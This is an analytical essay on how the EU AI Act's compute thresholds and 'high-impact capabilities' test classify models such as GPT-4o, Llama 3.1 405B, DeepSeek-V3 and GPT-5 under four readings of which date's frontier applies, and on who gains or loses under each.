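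### A fixed threshold or one that follows the largest training run

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the intended 10 to 20 models only briefly. Only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have estimates above it: xAI's Grok-3 and, with much less certainty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 such models by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If that is roughly right, the count will pass 20 during 2026.

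These are median figures, and the uncertainty is large. For the start of 2027, Epoch AI projects about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. The projection covers only notable models, such as those that set a record or that researchers cite often, and it counts a model and its later refinements as one. For the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues forecast between 25 and 2,007 models for the period from August 2025 to August 2026.

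The number of models near the top grows much more slowly. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 new models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, compared with a historical median of three a year. Epoch AI extrapolated the figure of 11 from past data and used it as an input to the projection, and its other scenarios assume anything from 3 to 56. Even so, a moving threshold such as "one tenth of the largest training run" is appealing because it would capture a fairly steady number of new models each year, while a fixed threshold captures more and more.

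Erben and colleagues describe this kind of threshold and see three drawbacks. First, developers would find it hard to plan, because the threshold would depend on what the largest company did next. Second, a leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a laboratory then announces an internal model trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of the laboratory's older models drop below it. Third, the threshold ignores improvements in algorithms, so it would miss a model that matched the most advanced ones with unusually little compute.

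Public information on the largest training run may also be out of date. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run in September 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though xAI had released that model in July 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have become about 6.5 times bigger in those fourteen months. Companies probably no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate the compute of newer runs, though it is also possible that growth has slowed.

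Erben and colleagues also consider scheduled reviews, which are predictable but may be too slow. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with reviews of the threshold twice a year. Each new threshold would have to allow for compute to double before the next review. The authority could publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds to help developers plan.

A threshold linked to the largest training run must also specify the date used for the comparison. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model that set the compute record at its release will have used only a tenth of the record compute about 17 months later. Whether the presumption still applies to it then depends on whether officials compare it with the largest run at that point or the largest at its release.

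### How fast the frontier rises

Compute growth is only an indirect sign of how quickly models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best public series for measuring capability itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines nearly 40 benchmarks so that models remain comparable even after individual tests have become too easy. The four-benchmark formula loses that comparability as its tests become too easy. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

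Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the rise of the frontier at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without that kind of reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. The change of pace matters a good deal for any rule that lets a model trail the leader slightly and still "match" it. If a model equals the leader on its release day and then stays the same, it remains within the permitted gap for about this long:

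| Permitted gap | Frontier rises 6 points a year | Frontier rises 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 months | 7 weeks |
| 5 points | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10 points | 20 months | 9 months |

If the cut-off were updated every six months, the frontier would typically rise by 7 points between updates. A regulator who allowed a gap of 5 points would therefore be using an outdated cut-off for part of every period.

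The frontier rises in jumps at irregular intervals. In Epoch AI's data, o1 set a record of 142.7 in December 2024 and held it for three and a half months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later with 147.1. But the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Gemini's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3's from 145.3 to 148.5. The data suggest, but don't prove, that o3 took the lead that April. The index isn't precise enough for a test that depends on the exact day one model overtook another.

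Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a change of method in November 2026 that provides better-founded estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A regulator could use these estimates to judge how likely a model is to match the most advanced models, and could set the required probability in advance. The Act doesn't specify that probability.

The model with the highest overall score does not necessarily lead in a particular field. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score in September 2026, with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra also led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. All three would count among the most advanced models on almost any definition, so the choice of field would matter more for models a little further behind.

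### Which day to measure

Officials can use these tools to establish reasonably well which models are near the frontier on a given day. They can easily identify the clear cases, and for borderline ones they can at least say how uncertain the answer is. They can also do this for past dates if someone has kept the results.

Suppose a model scores 140 on Epoch AI's index, and its provider notified the Commission of it in October 2024 and placed it on the market in February 2025. The record on the index was 136.6 (o1-mini) at notification, 142.7 (o1) at placement, and 166 by September 2026. If a model must at least match the record, this one passes on the first date and fails on the other two. A model with the same dates and a score of 145 fails only on the last. Testing the models again, or on more benchmarks, could make these scores more accurate, but it would not settle which of the three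 records Article 3(64) refers to.

Researchers who need a date pick one that suits their work. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. (Another page on its site uses the top five.) A model keeps that label even if many larger ones follow, much as it would under the placement reading. This makes sense for studying the history of AI, which involves comparing models with their contemporaries. Hobbhahn and colleagues want to give a regulator an up-to-date list, so they let models drop off it.

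Erben and colleagues come closest to the underlying question when they ask whether the aim is to learn what is coming next from the first models that cross a threshold, or to cover every model that has reached a certain level of capability. They consider such questions hard to answer from science alone, because the answers depend on what the regulation is for.

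## What each reading means for models released in 2024 and 2025

Under the placement reading, a model's release date determines which frontier the model has to match. Under every reading, it determines when the provider has to start complying, because the Act gives extra time for models that were already on the market.

### Two more years for older models

Under Article 111(3) (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of general-purpose models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of later models had to comply from the start, although the Commission couldn't fine them until August 2026. The law firm commentary *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, from Simmons & Simmons, calls the extra time sensible because providers need it to work out what the rules require and prepare for them.

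Article 111(3) postpones the duties for older general-purpose models until August 2027. Their providers have to comply by then even if nobody changes the models, whereas the European Union exempts most older high-risk AI systems unless someone significantly changes their design. Article 111(3) doesn't bring the deadline forward if a provider improves its model.

The European Commission's guidelines excuse providers from retraining older models where that isn't possible, and from retrieving information about training data where that would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must use their copyright policy and training-data summary to disclose and justify any such gaps. The guidelines contain no similar exemption from the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, such as evaluating models and reporting incidents.

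It is less clear whether Article 111(3) postpones only a provider's duties or also the model's classification. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter containing the classification rules has applied since 2 August 2025, and Article 113 makes no exception for older models. But the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* say the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to those models, which suggests nobody needs to classify them before then.

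Under the continuous reading, it makes little practical difference whether classification began in August 2025 or begins in August 2027. If it began in August 2025, the best models of that summer entered the class but have probably left it since, before any of their duties fell due. If it begins in August 2027, those models will be two years old when they are first compared with the most advanced models, and will almost certainly fall short. Either way, without the compute presumption, nearly every model released before August 2025 and not improved since would avoid the systemic-risk duties.

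### Models older than the law

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, nine days before the European Parliament voted for the Act. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, eight days before the Council gave its final approval. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July, after the Act was published in the Official Journal but before it entered into force. Under the placement reading, each of these models would be compared with the frontier on a day when the legal test did not yet apply. Even the Act's definition of "placing on the market" has applied only since February 2025.

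This doesn't necessarily make the placement reading retroactive in a way that EU law forbids. EU courts generally allow a new law to govern the future effects of a situation that began earlier, and the duties for these models lie entirely in the future. Article 111(3) itself applies the term "placed on the market" to events before the definition took effect, so the legislators evidently saw no problem with doing so.

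A stronger, practical objection is that OpenAI couldn't have taken the comparison into account when it chose GPT-4o's launch date. To avoid this problem, a court could treat every older model as if its provider had placed it on the market on 2 August 2025. GPT-4o would then have to match OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model from April 2025, and would fall short. But Article 111(3) doesn't provide for a substitute date.

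### GPT-4o

At its release, GPT-4o matched or beat the best available models on most public tests. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute. Outside estimates put it above 10^25 FLOP, but they rely largely on the model's benchmark results.

GPT-4o matches the most advanced models under the placement reading, but not under the continuous one. On Epoch AI's capability index, the leading model in September 2026 scored 36 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably the best model of summer 2024. That gap is too large to count as a "match" under any reasonable definition.

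Under the entry-into-force reading, GPT-4o has high-impact capabilities only if a model can "match" the leader while scoring slightly lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, after GPT-4o but before the Act entered into force, and it was somewhat stronger than GPT-4o on most tests. This reading sets the lowest bar for later models, but a higher bar than the placement reading for models released before August 2024.

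Under the notification reading, GPT-4o falls short of high-impact capabilities on any possible notification date. The duty to notify has existed only since August 2025, when o3 was already well ahead. If Article 111(3) also postpones this duty, as seems natural, OpenAI could notify the European Commission in July 2027 and contest the classification at the same time. OpenAI would have an easy case, since the Commission judges rebuttals by comparing the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Late notification would thus substitute for the missing exit procedure for older models.

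OpenAI may never need to make that argument. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though it kept the model available to developers through its API at the time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 and has since offered only limited access to it. If a company completely withdraws a closed model before August 2027, no one will have much reason to decide whether it belonged to the class. Many closed models from 2024 will probably be withdrawn by then.

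### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to calculate its training compute. Training a model of this type takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, a short piece of text. Llama has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

**6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP**

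The guidelines allow a 30% error in such estimates. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, it would be about 2.7 × 10^25, so the compute presumption still applies.

The comparison with the frontier is much closer. In Meta's own results at release, the model scored near GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it fell well short of GPT-4o on the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues later used. Whether it was among the most advanced models of July 2024 depends on which tests are used and how many models count. The result is nearly the same under the placement and entry-into-force readings because the two dates are only nine days apart. By late 2026 the model is far behind, so it does not qualify under the continuous reading, and it does not qualify under the notification reading on any date since August 2025.

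Anyone can download Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the guidelines, the Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, but neither Meta nor the Commission can delete the copies on other people's computers. Meta therefore can't end the model's use by withdrawing it, as OpenAI can with GPT-4o. The guidelines count use as part of a model's lifecycle, so under the placement reading Meta might keep its duties for as long as people run those copies.

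Some of those duties would achieve little. Meta can't add safeguards to copies of Llama it doesn't control, and protecting the weights against theft does little when anyone can download them. It could still test Llama for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, which might help the people who use it. But the placement reading could impose the duties for longest on open-weight models, whose providers can do least about the risks.

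Companies that build on Llama are also affected. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modification alone would exceed the threshold for the compute presumption. According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models* (2025), the company would also seem to lose the 2027 deadline if it made such a change after 2 August 2025. Meta could make an equally large change to Llama and keep the deadline, unless it carried out a new large pre-training run.

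### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which keeps training cheap. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The guidelines also count the compute a provider uses to generate unpublished training data, and DeepSeek did use some text from one of its other models, but this is very unlikely to have tripled the total. No presumption applies, so V3 belongs to the systemic-risk class only if it meets the definition itself or the Commission designates it.

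V3 may well have met the definition at release. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' February 2025 data, it ranked fifth of 33 models, ahead of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has high-impact capabilities if the reference model is GPT-4o, but not if it is OpenAI's o1-mini. OpenAI had also released the stronger full version of o1 about three weeks before V3. Under the placement reading, V3 is therefore in the class if "the most advanced" models are the top nine or ten, but not if they are only the top three.

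Two of the other readings are easier to apply. V3 probably has high-impact capabilities under the entry-into-force reading, because it outscored the leading models of summer 2024. It does not have them under the continuous reading in late 2026. The notification reading gives no answer, because a strong model below the threshold has no notification date on which to compare it with the leading models.

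If its updated V3 model is classed as having systemic risk, DeepSeek could lose three open-source exemptions as well as taking on the duties in Article 55. The European Commission explains that providers of genuinely open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk. DeepSeek published the updated V3 in March 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, so it has a good claim to the exemptions if the model doesn't have systemic risk.

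Llama's licence is more restrictive. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission from Meta. Under the guidelines, restrictions based on the number of users disqualify a licence, so Meta couldn't rely on the open-source exemptions even if Llama left the class.

DeepSeek can probably rely for now on the Commission's lenient practice towards models below 10^25 FLOP, but a court could still conclude that V3 has been a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk since the rules began to apply to it.

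### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off in Article 111(3). If it counts as a new model, OpenAI had to comply from the start. The European Commission expected companies already training or preparing a systemic-risk model on 2 August to notify the Commission by 16 August, so OpenAI could have done so after the launch.

The frontier hardly moved during those two weeks, so the placement and notification readings give the same result. GPT-5 scores about three points higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index, so it was clearly among the most advanced models on the day of its release. It also scores far above the August 2024 level, so it qualifies under the entry-into-force reading too.

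Under the continuous reading, the answer is different by late 2026, when GPT-5 is 16 points behind the leader. If a model can trail the leader by up to 10 points and still "match" it, then at the recent rate of 14 points a year, GPT-5 would have left the class in late April 2026, more than three months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission could then never have fined OpenAI for neglecting its ongoing duties for GPT-5, which led the field when the rules began to apply.

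The compute presumption prevents this if GPT-5's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which is very likely although OpenAI hasn't published a figure.

The guidelines treat o3 and GPT-5 quite differently, although their scores are only three points apart. If o3's provider can wait until 2027 to notify, the Commission would compare o3 with the frontier of 2027 and should accept a rebuttal. It would compare GPT-5 with the frontier of August 2025, which GPT-5 itself led. The older, slightly weaker model could then leave the class through a rebuttal, while the newer model's provider would not have the same opportunity. The Commission probably didn't intend this, and could avoid it by letting providers of newer models make a similar rebuttal once their models had aged.

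### New releases built on an old base

These examples assume that each product name refers to a separate model. But under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, even if it has a new name or is far more capable.

DeepSeek's releases are a good example because the company has documented how they relate to one another. It built its reasoning model R1 (January 2025) on the base of V3. It then trained that base further to produce V3.1 (August 2025), and trained V3.1 further to produce V3.2 (December 2025). Under paragraph 23 these are all one model, which DeepSeek first placed on the market in December 2024.

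DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5. The leading model in December 2024 was o1, about seven points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The mixed case, which fixes the frontier at the placement date but lets the model improve, therefore compares a model from the end of 2025 with the frontier of a year earlier, and V3.2 easily passes.

Under the strict placement reading, only the December 2024 version counts, so V3.2 has the same classification as the original V3, whatever V3.2 can do. This avoids the mismatch, but it is hard to defend for a model that gained so much in a year.

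If DeepSeek had trained V3.2 from scratch and reached the same capabilities, it would have placed a new model on the market in December 2025. To count as having high-impact capabilities, that model would have had to match the frontier of that month, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already overtaken GPT-5, and it might well have fallen short. Two products with the same capabilities and release date could therefore have a different status because one company reused an old base model and the other didn't.

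The choice also affects the deadline. The guidelines apply Article 111(3) to an older model throughout its lifecycle. Clifford Chance concludes that a provider can argue it keeps the 2027 deadline even if it modifies such a model after August 2025. On that view, DeepSeek doesn't have to meet even the ordinary duties for V3.2 until August 2027, but it would have had to meet them immediately for a newly pre-trained model. However, under the mixed case, reusing an old base makes systemic-risk status more likely once the duties apply.

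The Commission considered a narrower approach. According to Orrick, the draft guidelines allowed that a provider's own modifications might create a new model. Clifford Chance adds that earlier working documents set the threshold for this at a third of the original training compute. The final guidelines apply that threshold only to other companies' modifications.

Restoring it probably wouldn't have made V3.2 a new model. DeepSeek added about 840 billion tokens of training for V3.1, less than 6% of the original 14.8 trillion. A further stage of similar size came before V3.2, and DeepSeek put V3.2's post-training (later training that shapes how a model reasons and responds) at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. Together these come to roughly a quarter of the original compute. A model can apparently catch up with the following year's frontier with fairly little extra training, so a test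 based on compute would miss some of the updates that matter most. A test based on the change in capability would catch them, but someone would have to measure that change.

What counts as a new "large pre-training run" is also uncertain. The guidelines describe it as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities, but they give no minimum size. DeepSeek trained V3.1 on an extra 840 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but it was extending an existing model, so this probably wasn't a foundational run. Retraining half of an old model on many trillions of tokens would be harder to classify.

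Placement dates are harder to establish for closed models. OpenAI has not published which pre-training run GPT-5 came from, so outsiders can't determine its placement date with certainty. If GPT-5 used a base that OpenAI had already released in another product before August 2025, it would be an older model under paragraph 23. Its placement date would then be that of the earlier product, and its deadline would be August 2027. The Commission can ask OpenAI for the training history.

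A model with several versions has several scores. R1 and V3 are legally one model, but companies could use either version. Whether a model has high-impact capabilities presumably depends on its strongest version, since a provider could otherwise avoid that classification by keeping a weak version on sale.

### The cases compared

In the table, "in" means the model matches the most advanced models, and "out" means it does not. "Presumed in" means the model fails this comparison but stays in the class because of its training compute, at least until the Commission accepts a rebuttal. "Unclear" means the result depends on how many models count as the most advanced or how large a gap "match" allows. Results marked "est." rely on uncertain measurements, and the others should hold on any reasonable set of tests.

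| Model and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Placement | Continuous, late 2026 | Notification | Entry-into-force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Above 10^25 (est.) | In | Presumed in | Presumed in | Unclear, but presumed in |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Unclear, but presumed in | Presumed in | Presumed in | Unclear, but presumed in |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Unclear | Out | No date | In (est.) |
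| GPT-5, August 2025 | Above 10^25 (est.) | In | Presumed in | In | In |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 (est.) | Same as V3; in under the mixed case (est.) | Out | No date | In |

The table lists GPT-5 on the assumption that it is a new model, and lists V3.2 separately from V3 only to show the effect of the update. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, "presumed in" is an estimate because OpenAI hasn't published their training compute.

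Because of the compute presumption, the four readings currently give mostly the same results. GPT-4o, Llama and GPT-5 are in the class under all four, even where they are far behind the frontier. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Llama would certainly lose the presumption, GPT-4o almost certainly would and GPT-5 might. Under the continuous reading, any of these models that lost the presumption would then leave the class, while under the placement reading GPT-4o and GPT-5 would stay in it.

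The readings already give different results for DeepSeek's models, because no presumption applies to them. V3.2 is in the class under the entry-into-force reading but not under the continuous one, and its status under the placement reading depends on how one treats updates. The Commission is also least likely to raise the question for these models, since it relies so heavily on the compute threshold.

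### Who gains and who loses

Early providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most to lose from the placement reading. They release several leading models a year, and each one stays in the systemic-risk class until they withdraw it or the Commission removes it. Under the continuous reading, each new flagship helps push the previous one out of the class. They also have a reason to keep old models on sale under this reading, since those models soon cost less to maintain.

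The placement reading increases the number of models in the class much more than the number of companies. According to Clifford Chance, the drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Under the placement reading, the number of providers could stay in that range for years while each provider's list of models grew. Under the entry-into-force reading, the number of providers would exceed 15 fairly quickly, because more and more companies can now train a model that matches the best of August 2024.

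The placement reading favours late entrants over earlier providers. A company might release its first model in late 2026, with a score of 150 and training compute below 10^25 FLOP. Under the placement reading, it would have no systemic-risk duties because the model is well short of the frontier, but OpenAI would still have them for GPT-5, which is just as capable. Under the continuous reading neither model has high-impact capabilities, and under the entry-into-force reading both do. A late entrant above the compute threshold would first have to convince the Commission, but it would have strong evidence.

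The strict placement reading also favours a company that quickly improves a weak model. The mixed case removes that advantage but may overcorrect. The longer a company keeps improving the same base model, the older the frontier it has to stay below, so it will almost inevitably enter the class eventually. It can avoid this by pre-training a new model, which is expensive and does not make anything safer.

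Entering the class has greater consequences for **open-weight developers** because they can lose their open-source exemptions. Leaving it is also harder because they can't end a model's use by switching it off. The continuous reading suits them best. The entry-into-force reading would be the worst for them, since it would eventually cover even small, free models.

The status of an open model also affects companies that modify it. Because V3's status is unclear, a company that uses more than a third of V3's training compute, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, to modify it can't be sure which duties it has. If V3 is in the class, the company becomes a provider whose version the guidelines presume to have high-impact capabilities, even if that version's total compute is less than half the threshold. Otherwise, the company has only the ordinary duties.

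When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use a substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. Under the continuous reading, a rival's launch could end an old model's systemic-risk status and so make this limit a hundred times lower. A company partway through modifying the model could then become a provider with ordinary duties, even though the model had just become less important to the regulator. A fixed status would avoid this.

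**Users of older models** might benefit from the placement reading, because the provider has to keep testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A hospital that built software on GPT-5 would probably welcome that. But the expense also gives the provider a reason to withdraw the model, which would force the hospital to move to a new one and test its software again. Under the continuous reading, the model might stay available longer, but with less scrutiny.

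Users of closed models keep the protection of documentation in either case, because providers must supply it whether or not a model has systemic-risk status. Open-source models are exempt from that duty unless they have the status. If DeepSeek-V3 has it and then loses it, DeepSeek can claim the exemption and stop updating the documentation for companies that build on the model. Those companies would still have the weights and could test the model themselves, but many small ones lack the staff.
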